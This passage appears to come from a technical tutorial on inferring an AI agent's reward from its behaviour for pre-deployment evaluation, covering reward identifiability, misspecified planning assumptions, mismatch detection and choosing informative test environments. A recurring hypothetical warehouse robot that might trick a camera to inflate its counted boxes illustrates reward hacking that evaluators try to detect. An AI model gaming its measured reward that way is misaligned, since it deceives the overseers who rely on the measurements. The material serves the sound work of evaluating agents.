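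K and K′ are kernels, functions that are large for similar inputs and small for different ones. Roughly, the formula estimates how often experts with a reward like R were in a similar state and took a similar action. Multiplying the prior by these likelihoods for all n observations of a new agent gives the posterior up to a constant factor.

The proof goes like this:

1. As m grows, the numerator approaches the joint density of states, actions and rewards, and the denominator approaches the density of rewards. Their ratio therefore approaches the true likelihood. This requires training rewards that cover the whole space of possible rewards, smooth densities, and kernels that narrow at a suitable rate.
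2. Call two rewards equivalent if they give every observation the same probability, and treat each equivalence class as a single parameter. Different classes now always predict different data, so this new parameter is identifiable.
3. Measure the distance between two classes by the total absolute difference between their predicted distributions. This distance is zero only when the classes are the same.
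4. Apply Schwartz's theorem from 1965. The posterior concentrates around the truth if the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of it, and if statistical tests can separate the truth from everything outside such a neighbourhood with errors that shrink to zero. Mandyam and colleagues assume the first condition. The second follows because the possible rewards form a closed and bounded set and different classes predict different data.
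5. Translate the result back to individual rewards. For any small distance ε, the posterior probability of rewards whose predictions are within ε of the true reward's approaches 1.

The theorem doesn't establish how quickly this happens or how the posterior spreads its probability within the class. It also requires unlimited training data. With a finite training set, K′ depends on how close a reward is to the training rewards, so the method can assign a higher probability to one equivalent reward than to another for reasons unrelated to the new agent's behaviour.

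Mandyam and colleagues used only a few training rewards in their experiments. On a two-by-two grid, they trained on examples from two rewards, and their posterior was more concentrated around the true reward than those of three comparison methods. Some of that concentration may have come from the choice of training rewards.

One study used a simulation of sepsis treatment to measure how much true reward an agent would lose by maximising a reward drawn from the posterior. With fewer than 1,000 demonstrations, the loss was consistently lower than for AVRIL, the amortised method that trains on a single agent. But equivalent rewards lead to the same behaviour in the original environment, so this measure can't show whether the posterior gives the true reward more probability than its equivalents.

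### Finding out what the data contributed

An evaluator can separate the contributions of the data and the prior in four steps:

1. Refit under a second prior that makes the most worrying rewards more likely. With an accurate network, this only requires multiplying its density by the new prior, dividing by the old one and rescaling, as long as the old prior covers the same rewards.
2. Compare the posterior with the prior for combinations of weights as well as single ones.
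3. Sample many rewards from within one equivalence class, and simulate how agents with those rewards would behave in the new environment.
4. Report the quantities that are the same across the class separately from those that vary.

The second step shows why contraction for single weights can mislead. With equal priors, the robot's behaviour determines θ₁ + θ₂ (100% contraction) but gives no information about θ₁ − θ₂ (zero contraction). Contraction for each weight is 50%, which on its own would suggest that the data were moderately informative about both.

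Even high contraction can depend on the prior. When the prior for θ₁ is narrow, contraction for θ₂ is 99% because the prior assumes that θ₁ is close to zero, so nearly all of the total must belong to θ₂. This contraction is therefore not strong evidence that the robot wants a high camera count. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, explain that data can change beliefs about an unidentified parameter if the prior links it to an identified one. To detect this, the evaluator can compare the posterior with prior draws that have the same total. Here the two distributions would be identical.

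For the third step, *Issues of parameterization and computation for posterior inference in partially identified models* (Lee and Gustafson, 2024) recommends separating the parameters into φ and λ before sampling, because standard MCMC can explore unidentified directions very slowly. The method samples φ from its posterior and λ from a convenient distribution given φ, then weights the samples to match the intended prior. It generally worked better than standard MCMC in the paper's tests with missing data, though a suitable separation can be hard to find.

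For an entropy-regularised agent, Cao and colleagues' formula for equivalent rewards splits the reward into φ, the policy π, and λ, the value function V. The evaluator draws a policy from the posterior and combines it with many value functions, drawn or weighted according to the prior. Each combination gives a different reward that leads to the same observed behaviour.

### Quantities that do not depend on the choice of reward

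Shaping shifts the value of every policy equally, so the difference in value between two policies is the same for every reward in the class, provided the transitions and discount factor stay the same. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that log π(a | s) can therefore replace the unknown reward when τ is 1.

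For example, suppose an agent takes route A 80% of the time and route B 20% of the time, and its choice has no later consequences. The substitute rewards are log 0.8 = −0.22 and log 0.2 = −1.61. Always taking A is therefore worth 1.39 more per trip than always taking B, whatever the actual rewards are. The same substitution predicts how the agent would behave if the evaluator removed some of its options.

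van der Laan and colleagues also provide confidence intervals for such quantities without a prior over rewards. Estimating the policy with a flexible model and using it directly can bias the result. Their method adds a correction based on the difference between the agent's recorded actions and the actions the estimated policy predicts, with a similar term for transitions. This removes the main part of the bias, so the intervals have the right coverage when there are many independent episodes and the estimates are accurate enough. The method assumes that the discount factor is known and that every action has at least some minimum probability, so it is unlikely to be reliable for a single short episode.

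### When to use the mean reward

For an entropy-regularised agent, equivalent rewards differ only by shaping terms, and an average of shaping terms is another shaping term. An agent trained on the mean of several equivalent rewards will therefore behave the same way in the observed environment as an agent trained on any one of them. In one of Mandyam and colleagues' tests, on a five-by-five grid, the posterior mean would lead an agent to the correct corner, even though the inferred rewards for some other squares were wrong.

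Equivalent rewards can lead to different behaviour in a new environment, and their mean can hide the difference. With equal priors, each of the warehouse robot's reward weights has a mean of 1. Under this mean reward, shelving a box is worth 0.5 more than tricking the camera, so an agent would choose the trick only 0.7% of the time. Averaged over the full posterior, the probability is 25%, because there is a 24% chance that θ₁ is below 0.5, in which case the robot would usually choose the trick. As with the delivery robot's penalty, the evaluator should average the predicted behaviour over the full posterior.

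The 25% still depends on the prior, so the evaluator should also report the probability at which the decision changes. With the gain of 1 and the loss of 50 from the original warehouse example, deployment is worthwhile only if the probability of the camera reward is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. People with different priors can compare their own probabilities with that threshold.

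## Testing the assumption about how the agent plans

Every posterior over rewards depends on an assumption about how the agent plans. If the evaluator doesn't know how the agent plans, they have to infer both the reward and the planner from one trajectory.

### Many pairs fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a pair (p, R), a planner and a reward that together produce the policy p(R). Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly cannot rule out any reward, because for every R some planner turns R into that policy. Suppose the delivery robot always goes round the flowerbed. All these pairs explain it:

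| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the best route | Crossing the flowerbed costs 4 |
| Takes the worst route | The first reward with every sign reversed |
| Goes round, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the robot does, 0 for anything else |

The second pair produces the same behaviour as the first in every environment, since minimising −R is the same as maximising R. No new situation can therefore distinguish these pairs, whereas a locked door could distinguish the two rewards in the two-room example.

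A preference for simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so a program for any pair that fits must be about as long as the shortest program for the policy, or longer. The last two pairs in the table need only a line or two more than that. A realistic pair also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are, which probably makes it longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step from the complexity of human biases, but do not prove it. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original, because a program that minimises costs is no longer than one that maximises rewards. (All of this assumes a programming language in which such basic operations are short.)

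Armstrong and Mindermann worried about machines that infer what people want and then act on it, where confusing R with −R would be disastrous. Predicting an AI agent's behaviour is easier. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, one of them notes that data never change the relative probability of two physical theories with identical predictions, but that this doesn't matter in practice because either theory works equally well. Similarly, an evaluator who confuses the first two pairs will still predict the robot correctly. The confusion matters if the evaluator trains another agent on the inferred reward, or wants to know what the robot would do with a better planner. The last two pairs are less useful even for prediction, because they only describe behaviour in situations the evaluator has already seen.

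### Where a planner could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions that cannot be inferred from behaviour. The simplest option is to assume a planner, usually the Boltzmann rule. An observer can reasonably assume that an agent trained to score highly takes better actions more often than worse ones, but this doesn't establish how far ahead the agent plans or what kinds of mistakes it makes.

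Another option is to learn the planner from agents whose rewards are known, which Supervised Reward Inference does implicitly. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases this way in 2019. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) report in *Human irrationality* that the benefit was very limited and that Shah's team blamed their brittle neural planner. For AI agents, training rewards are trustworthy labels only if there is independent evidence that the agents pursue them. For example, if the agents are small enough, the developer can compute the correct policy and compare it with theirs.

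The evaluator can also choose a family of planners with a few unknown settings, such as the temperature and the discount factor, and infer these settings along with the reward. As with mistaken beliefs, the simulator then draws the settings from a prior, and the posterior over rewards becomes wider.

### A short-sighted agent read as a far-sighted one

Suppose a robot can collect one of two parcels. The near parcel is two steps away and has a known reward of 1. The far parcel is ten steps away and has an unknown reward w. The robot multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ and chooses between the parcels by the Boltzmann rule with a temperature of 0.1.

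The robot is short-sighted, with γ = 0.7, and w is really 5. The near parcel is then worth 0.49 to it and the far one 0.14, so it picks the near parcel 97% of the time. An evaluator who assumes that γ is 0.99 has to explain the same choices with a different w:

| Assumed γ | Inferred w | Predicted choice of the "far" parcel if both are two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (correct) | 5.0 | almost 100% |
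| 0.8 | 2.7 | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 93% |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 5% |

Every row fits the recorded choices perfectly. With γ fixed at 0.99, a flat prior and 1,000 recorded choices, the 95% credible interval for w runs from about 0.66 to 0.74. More data would narrow the interval around the wrong value. The evaluator would conclude that the robot has little interest in the far parcel, even though the robot would take that parcel almost every time if it were closer.

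Chan and colleagues measured how much a wrong assumption about planning harms reward inference. They simulated agents with several kinds of bias in small random environments, computed exact posteriors over 64 candidate rewards, and recorded the probability assigned to the true reward. When they treated biased agents as Boltzmann-rational, the posterior could be worse than the prior, so ignoring the behaviour would have been better. Because the posteriors were exact, a more accurate network would not have helped.

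They also found that assuming a roughly correct planner is often good enough. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still gave better posteriors than assuming the Boltzmann rule. So did confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon.

Short-sightedness can even make an agent's reward easier to infer if the evaluator models it correctly. In one test, a simulated driver with one of four equally likely rewards had to merge between two cars. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under all four, so the behaviour provided only 0.004 units of information about the reward. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if the reward for speed was high enough. That driver's behaviour provided 0.696 units, about as much as ruling out two of the four rewards.

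### Which errors are tolerable

Skalse and Abate worked out which wrong assumptions about the planner are harmless. If the evaluator wrongly assumes a perfectly rational agent, the error is never harmless. Under the Boltzmann assumption, the inferred reward still has the correct optimal policies as long as the real agent gives every action some probability and takes the best actions most often. The short-sighted robot fails this condition because the far parcel is the better choice under the evaluator's discount factor. An entropy-regularised agent can also fail it, because it allows for its own future mistakes and so might prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections.

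Even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can make the inferred reward seriously wrong. Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination or take a two-step detour. Its discount factor is 0.98, but the evaluator assumes 0.99. We can change any reward by adding 0.98X for the first step of the detour and subtracting X for the second. At a discount factor of 0.98 these changes cancel out, so the agent behaves the same whatever X is. At 0.99, they change the value of the detour by 0.98X − 0.99X = −0.01X. With X = 1,000 the detour becomes 10 worse, and with X = −1,000 it becomes 10 better. The evaluator sees the same behaviour in both cases and so infers the same reward, which cannot be close to both true rewards.

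Skalse and Abate prove that any error of this kind, however small, can produce a reward at least half the maximum distance from the truth. The same applies to errors about how the environment responds to actions. As with the sticking door, a justified prior on the size of the rewards limits the effect of the error. If X is at most 10, the value of the detour changes by at most 0.1.

They also show that a tiny change in behaviour can correspond to a complete reversal of the reward. At a temperature of 1, an agent that gets 0.01 more for action A than for action B picks A 50.25% of the time, compared with 49.75% if the reward is reversed. Excluding very small rewards does not solve the problem, because potential shaping can make a reward look large without affecting behaviour.

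Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they also started with a worst case. With continuous actions, an agent can be arbitrarily close to the assumed planner in every state, and the evaluator can still infer a badly wrong reward. The proof changes the agent's behaviour only at the recorded actions. For example, suppose the assumed planner spreads its actions evenly between 0 and 1, while the real agent is 1,000 times as likely as the planner to act within one interval a millionth wide. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is only 0.006, but the evaluator's likelihood for an action in that interval is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

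A real agent is unlikely to differ from the model at precisely the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition, strong log-concavity, which requires the log-probability of each action to curve downwards by at least some amount c as the reward parameters move away from their best-fitting values. Then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real and assumed policies

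The divergence is averaged over the states the agent visits, with both policies using the true reward. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. In the parcel example the divergence is about 34, so a large error is unsurprising. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause, but the bound is very loose for far-sighted agents. For example, the bound is 200 with two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99.

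Their experiments supported the hopeful result. In gridworlds with simulated biases, the error in the inferred reward grew at most linearly with the divergence. They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the assumed planner moved from near-optimal play towards the imitated human policy.

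Each experiment had only one unknown reward parameter, and the theory assumes that the data determine the reward uniquely. Skalse and Abate object to that assumption, and also point out that two rewards can have similar parameters but rank policies very differently. The hopeful result is most relevant to an evaluator when the reward has a few weights that the behaviour can determine, and offers little reassurance about weights that only the prior determines.

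### Agents whose preferences change over time

A constant discount factor is an assumption, and hyperbolic discounting seems to describe people better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefit afterwards. With k = 1, buying the membership and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home, worth 0. But once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

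The agent's behavior depends on how it handles this conflict. A resolute agent follows its original plan and exercises. A naive agent buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it never buys the membership. An evaluator who assumed a constant discount factor might watch the naive agent and infer that it gets reward from buying memberships.

Knowing the agent's discounting rule does not remove the ambiguity about its reward. Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any environment with episodes of limited length, every reward has an alternative that produces the same behaviour under the agent's own rule but different optimal policies under a constant discount factor. The only exception is when the two rules agree on how much less a reward is worth after one step. They leave the effect of assuming the wrong rule to future work.

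### What a wrong planner does to NPE

Assuming the wrong planner can make NPE give a wrong answer even when the real episode resembles the training data. If an evaluator trained a network on simulated robots with γ = 0.99, the training data would include many robots that pick the near parcel 97% of the time. The network would return a narrow posterior around w = 0.70, which is correct for that planner, and would pass every test on simulated robots. MCMC with the same planner would give the same wrong answer.

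If the episode is unlike the training data, the network's output may not even match the posterior implied by the model. In the example with a normal prior and normal noise, almost all simulated observations lie between −5 and 5. For a real observation of 10, the exact posterior is N(5, 0.5), which is far too confident if the model is wrong. The network might return that posterior or any other distribution, however narrow.

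Part of the problem is the training objective. Mittal and colleagues point out that NPE has to train on data simulated from the assumed model, whereas the reverse Kullback–Leibler objective can use data from any source, including real recordings. An evaluator with many fully recorded episodes could therefore train on them, which should bring the network closer to the posterior that MCMC would give but would not correct the assumed planner.

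### Detecting a mismatch

The encoder provides a way to spot unusual episodes:

1. Encode thousands of simulated episodes, and calculate the mean and covariance of the results.
2. Measure how far each of a separate set of simulated episodes lies from the mean, allowing for the spread in each direction.
3. Encode the real episode and measure its distance in the same way. If it is further out than 99% of the simulated ones, do not trust the posterior.

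In the normal example, an observation of 10 is seven standard deviations from the mean and would fail on its own. Comparing groups of episodes can reveal smaller differences. A single observation of 0.5 is unremarkable, but an average of 0.5 over 100 independent observations is 3.5 standard errors from the expected value of zero.

However, the encoder may have discarded the evidence of a mismatch. Under the assumed planner, the number of times the delivery robot crosses the flowerbed contains all the information about its penalty for crossing, so training doesn't require the encoder to keep the order of the trips. If the encoder drops the order, the robot that alternates between routes would get the same encoding as an ordinary robot with the same number of crossings. The evaluator still needs posterior predictive checks on features the encoder can discard.

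Skalse and Abate note that a Boltzmann-rational agent with a suitable reward can reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability. If the evaluator allows every possible reward, no amount of behaviour from such a policy in one environment can be evidence against the assumption that the agent is Boltzmann-rational. A test can reject that assumption only if the evaluator restricts the reward, the agent's choices depend on its history, or the same reward has to explain behaviour in several environments.

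### Repairing it

One repair is to include unexplained errors in the simulator. In the normal example, the evaluator could add an extra error with a standard deviation of 10 to a random 10% of the training simulations. For an observation of 10, the correct posterior is then about N(0.1, 0.99), almost the same as the prior. For an observation of 2, the extra error has only a 4% chance of being present, so the posterior hardly changes. Training on these simulations teaches the network to give wider posteriors for strange data without losing much precision on ordinary data.

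The evaluator can also test the network on a few real agents with trustworthy reward labels. Suppose its 90% credible intervals contain the true reward for only 11 out of 20 agents. A well-calibrated network would do this badly less than once in 10,000 tests, so this one is clearly miscalibrated. But 20 cases are too few to correct the intervals precisely, since the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 77%. The cases may be more useful for choosing between planning assumptions. If assuming short-sighted planning recovers the known rewards and assuming far-sighted planning does not, the evaluator can retrain the network on short-sighted agents. This only helps if the agent under test plans like the labelled ones.

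### When the error term absorbs the signal

Like the residual in driver models, a term for unexplained errors can hide a meaningful deviation in behavior. For driver pair 426, the model with correlated errors treated a lasting deviation as error, while the model with independent errors had attributed it to the driver's braking. When inferring an agent's reward, such a deviation might be the only sign of danger.

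Suppose the warehouse robot has a 10% prior probability of wanting a high camera count. Given the chance to trick the camera, a robot with that reward does so 90% of the time, and a robot with the shelf reward 0.1% of the time. The evaluator then adds an error term that treats 10% of behaviour as unexplained and equally likely to go either way:

| Error term | Probability of the camera reward after one trick | After two tricks in one episode |
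|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Each choice may be unexplained | 65% | 97% |
| A whole episode may be unexplained, with the same choice throughout | 65% | 63% |

In the last row, a second trick adds no evidence for the camera reward, because one unexplained cause accounts for both tricks. Zhang and Sun dealt with this problem in driving with strong priors that favoured small errors. Similarly, reducing the unexplained share from 10% to 1% raises the probability after one trick from 65% to 94%. But the evaluator has to choose that share before knowing how good the planner is, and too small a share brings back the original overconfidence. It is therefore worth running the inference with and without the error term and looking closely at any episode where the answers differ.

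## Choosing further observations that narrow the reward

Behaviour in one environment determines an agent's reward only up to potential shaping, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also explains. To narrow the reward further, the evaluator has to change the environment, compare agents that plan differently, rule out some rewards in advance, or find evidence other than ordinary behaviour.

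### Putting the agent in other environments

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. Experimental unidentifiability means that two rewards cannot be told apart from behaviour in the observed environment but could be in another. Representational unidentifiability means that two rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment, so they express the same incentives differently.

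Amin and Singh study perfectly rational agents whose rewards depend only on the state. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states are equivalent for them to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by a positive number never changes which action is best. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can set the transition probabilities freely can remove all the experimental ambiguity with a small, logarithmic number of environments. The exception is an agent with the same reward in every state, which no experiment can rule out because any behaviour is optimal for it.

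Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also add a known reward to the agent's own unknown reward in each task. Their algorithm gives one reference state a reward of zero. From every other state, the agent can either stay forever or move to the reference state forever, so it stays only if the total reward for staying is positive. Suppose the agent's own reward for a state is 0.3, and the observer knows only that it lies between −1 and 1:

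| Added reward | Agent's choice | Remaining range for its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stays | 0 to 1 |
| −0.5 | Leaves | 0 to 0.5 |
| −0.25 | Stays | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| −0.375 | Leaves | 0.25 to 0.375 |

Each task halves the range for all states at once, so seven tasks are enough to estimate every reward to within 0.01. The added rewards also supply a scale, so two reward functions lead to the same optimal policies in all such tasks only if they differ by a constant.

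Amin and colleagues considered a machine that learns what a person wants. An evaluator studying an AI agent cannot easily add a known amount to the agent's unknown reward, but can vary its environment instead. For example, the agent could choose between staying in one state and entering a lottery between its best and worst states. The odds at which the agent switches from one option to the other show where the state's reward lies between the worst and the best.

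The guarantee no longer holds if the evaluator has no control over the tasks, since they may all be alike. Amin and colleagues can then only bound the number of tasks in which the learner makes a serious mistake. Records of routine work may therefore be enough to predict routine work, but not what the agent would do in an unusual situation.

If the reward can depend on where the agent ends up, the evaluator cannot rule out potential shaping, even with a free choice of environments. In the two-room example, the locked door separates reward 1 (1 for each step that begins in B) from reward 2 (9 for moving from A, −9 for moving from B) only because reward 2 is given for attempting to move, even when the door blocks the agent. If reward 2 were instead given only when the agent reached the other room, no change to the door would separate the two rewards, as long as the discount factor stayed at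 0.9.

### Comparing agents with different discount factors

A different discount factor separates even those two rewards. If it falls to 0.5, moving from A is worth 0.5 to an agent with reward 1 and 4.5 to an agent with either version of reward 2, so the first agent moves 62% of the time and the second 98.9% of the time.

Cao and colleagues proved that two agents with the same reward reveal it up to a constant if their discount factors or environments differ in a suitable way. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a computer can check. Both policies have to fit the same r(s, a), so at a temperature of 1, every state and action must satisfy

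log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)]

With n states and k actions, these are nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. A constant added to the reward always drops out, so at most 2n − 1 of the equations can be independent. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if 2n − 1 of them are independent.

In the two rooms, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 give four equations, of which three are independent, so the condition holds. The spare equation tests the assumptions, because it requires the log-odds of moving from A and from B to have the same sum at both discount factors. If the sums differ, no shared reward explains both agents, and the evaluator should question the assumed planner.

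Rolland and colleagues confirmed the condition on a grid of 100 squares, where the agent sometimes moved in a random direction. They recovered the reward up to a constant when they changed how often it did so, and also when they changed only the discount factor.

However, observing more agents can't identify the whole reward if the environment contains something that the agents can't influence, such as the weather. An agent that gets extra reward on windy days can't cause them, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the extra reward. The observations may still be enough to predict optimal behaviour in a new environment. On a windy grid, Rolland and colleagues found that observing four agents, each under a different pattern of wind, was enough to train an optimal agent for a new pattern. More generally, such prediction is possible exactly when observing an agent in the new environment would not narrow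 the reward further. An evaluator planning a single deployment can aim for this condition, which is easier to meet than identifying the whole reward.

### Differences too small to measure

The rank condition assumes exact knowledge of the policies. Cao and colleagues warn that when the policies are estimated, the equations must also be well conditioned, so that small errors in the data do not become large errors in the reward.

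Suppose the observer must infer the two weights from the earlier example, w₁ for being in B and w₂ for moving. Moving from A is worth γw₁ + (1 − γ)w₂. The true reward is reward 1, and the observer has 2,000 steps at each of two discount factors. The pairs 0.9 and 0.5, and 0.9 and 0.89, both satisfy the rank condition. The 95% confidence interval for w₂ is about ±0.24 with the first pair and about ±12 with the second, which is wide enough to include reward 2's value of 9.

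Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an observer can confuse even a reward and its opposite. Their agent gets a reward of 1 for being in the second of two states. Its actions don't affect where it goes in one environment, but in the other, one action in the first state slightly raises the chance of staying there. If the increase is five percentage points, the agent avoids that action 51% of the time, and an agent with the opposite reward avoids it 49% of the time. Even though the rank condition holds, an observer would need over 4,000 visits to the first state to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the correct reward.

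They therefore measure how different two environments are by the angles between their sets of shaping terms. A small angle means that some change to the reward is almost pure shaping in both environments, so the change is hard to detect in either. If the angles are large enough, a reward that fits both agents closely will work in any new environment. They also prove that a reward inferred from one agent can work after small changes to its environment. This is compatible with the sticking-door example, where a tiny change had a huge effect, because their rewards are bounded and do not depend on an action's outcome.

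The discount factors may also be unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the assumed values are wrong, either no reward fits or exactly one does, and it may be false. In the two rooms, suppose two agents with reward 1 have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, but the observer assumes 0.9 and 0.7. The observer would infer w₁ = 1.1 and w₂ = −0.9, which fits both agents perfectly. Adding a third agent with a discount factor of 0.2 would not expose the error if the observer had to infer that factor too, because the same false reward would fit the agent's choices with a factor of 0.55. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, however, only a small set of discount factors fitted more than two experts.

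A developer could train several agents on one reward with different discount factors, but the agents might not all pursue that reward. Changing the environment of a single agent avoids this problem. However, Rolland and colleagues assume that the agent adapts optimally to each change, and a trained policy may keep acting as it did before.

### Ruling out rewards in advance

If the reward depends only on the state, a single policy may be enough to determine it up to a constant. Cao and colleagues give a test for environments where every action has a definite outcome. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either from the same state in one step. The policy is enough exactly when chains of links connect all the states.

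Suppose a robot goes from a depot to a customer it chooses, then back to the depot. The customers are linked to one another, but the depot is linked to none of them. Adding c to the reward at the depot and subtracting c/γ at every customer doesn't change the robot's behaviour, so the evaluator can learn which customers the robot favours but not whether it likes being at the depot. If the robot can also wait at the depot, the depot becomes linked to the customers and this ambiguity disappears.

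Rolland and colleagues note that the general form of this test is also the condition for identifying an unrestricted reward from two discount factors in one environment. An evaluator who can observe the agent under a second discount factor therefore doesn't need the state-only assumption.

The assumption is partly testable, because most policies fit no state-only reward. In the two rooms, the log-odds of moving from A and from B must be exact opposites, so an agent that moves 71% of the time from both rooms would fail this test. But an agent with reward 2 would pass, and the evaluator would wrongly infer reward 1.

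Assuming that the reward depends on a few known features can help identify it, even when part of the environment is beyond the agent's control. Rolland and colleagues modelled a firm that chooses its investment while its productivity changes at random. The equations for two versions of the firm had a rank of 552, below the 799 needed for identification. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities made the weights exactly identifiable.

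This only works if the features differ in the observed environments. While the warehouse camera works, we can infer only the sum of the robot's weights on shelved and counted boxes, θ₁ + θ₂ = 2, from its behaviour. If the camera misses every fifth box, the robot earns θ₁ + 0.8θ₂ per shelved box on average, and measuring this to within 0.1 gives θ₂ to within 0.5. With the camera switched off, the robot earns only θ₁ per shelved box, so the same precision gives θ₂ to within 0.1.

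### Adding other kinds of evidence

Choices between whole episodes, ratings and interruptions can also carry information about a reward. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, combine four kinds of feedback in one posterior by giving each its own likelihood:

| Feedback | What its probability depends on |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | How much better each chosen action is than the alternatives, by the Boltzmann rule |
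| Comparison of two trajectories | The difference between their total rewards |
| Rating | Where a trajectory's total reward falls between learned thresholds |
| Stop | The accumulated cost of the agent's mistakes so far, with older ones counting less |

The system extends AVRIL, which trains one network for the reward and another for the Q-function. It adds up the log-likelihoods of the different kinds of feedback, so the user doesn't have to choose how to weight comparisons relative to demonstrations, but still has to specify or infer how noisy each kind is.

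Baur and colleagues trained agents on the inferred rewards and scored them by the true ones. A score of 100 matches an agent trained on the true reward, and 0 matches random behaviour:

| Environment | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
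| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

On the grids, the system did about as well as MCMC or better with roughly a thirtieth of the computation. Combining kinds of feedback helped partly because it provided more feedback. The grid experiments used 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration, and the last column uses all of them. When Baur and colleagues held the total amount of feedback fixed, a single informative kind often beat a mixture on the grids, while mixtures matched or beat the best single kind in the other environments.

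Combining feedback also protected against errors in most of the likelihoods. On two of the grids, the full system kept at least 90% of its score when the comparisons, ratings or stops were noisier than the model assumed or differed from its assumptions in other ways, but only 38 to 50% when the demonstrations were noisier than assumed. All the feedback was simulated, so these tests do not cover the less regular errors that people make.

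The system can score highly without finding the true reward. Baur and colleagues also measured the distance between the inferred and true rewards on the grids, ignoring differences in shaping, scale and constants. With all four kinds of feedback, the distance was still 0.38 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match. The posterior treats the reward for each state and action as a separate normal distribution, so it cannot represent a trade-off such as θ₁ + θ₂ = 2.

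Demonstrations and stops can't distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping, because their likelihoods depend only on differences between actions in the same state, which shaping leaves unchanged. Comparisons and ratings could, because their likelihoods depend on total rewards, and shaping changes the total for a short clip according to where the clip starts and ends. Suppose one clip shows a step spent in B and another shows a move from A to B. A judge with reward 1 would prefer the first clip 73% of the time, and a judge with reward 2 would almost never prefer it.

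But the agent itself has to compare the clips. If a person compares them, the answers give information about the reward that person wants, which may not be the one the agent pursues. The evaluator would have to offer the agent a choice between the two clips and have reason to think that its answer reflects the reward behind its actions.

### Choosing the next environment

Testing every environment is expensive, so the evaluator should start with the most informative. The expected information gain of an environment e is

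U(e) = average of log[ p(w | x, e) / p(w) ], over rewards w from the current posterior and episodes x simulated with them in e

Here p(w) is the current posterior and p(w | x, e) is what it would become after the new episode. If rewards 1 and 2 are equally likely, the most that any observation can provide is log 2 = 0.69. For a single choice in the two rooms:

| Situation | Moves under reward 1 | Moves under reward 2 | Expected information gain |
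|---|---|---|---|
| In A, door open, γ = 0.9 | 71% | 71% | 0 |
| In A, door open, γ = 0.5 | 62% | 98.9% | 0.13 |
| In A, door locked, γ = 0.9 | 50% | 99.99% | 0.22 |
| In B, door locked, γ = 0.9 | 4% | 99.9% | 0.60 |

Starting the agent in B with the door locked almost settles the question in one step, but the calculation assumes that the agent knows about the lock. An agent with reward 1 that didn't know would still leave B 29% of the time, and the evaluator would wrongly count each departure as 24 to 1 evidence for reward 2. A wrong assumption about the agent can cause the largest errors in the situations that look most informative.

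Amin and Singh studied the case where the observer can use only a fixed set of environments. They proved that always picking the environment that adds the most information is as good as the best possible selection, up to logarithmic factors.

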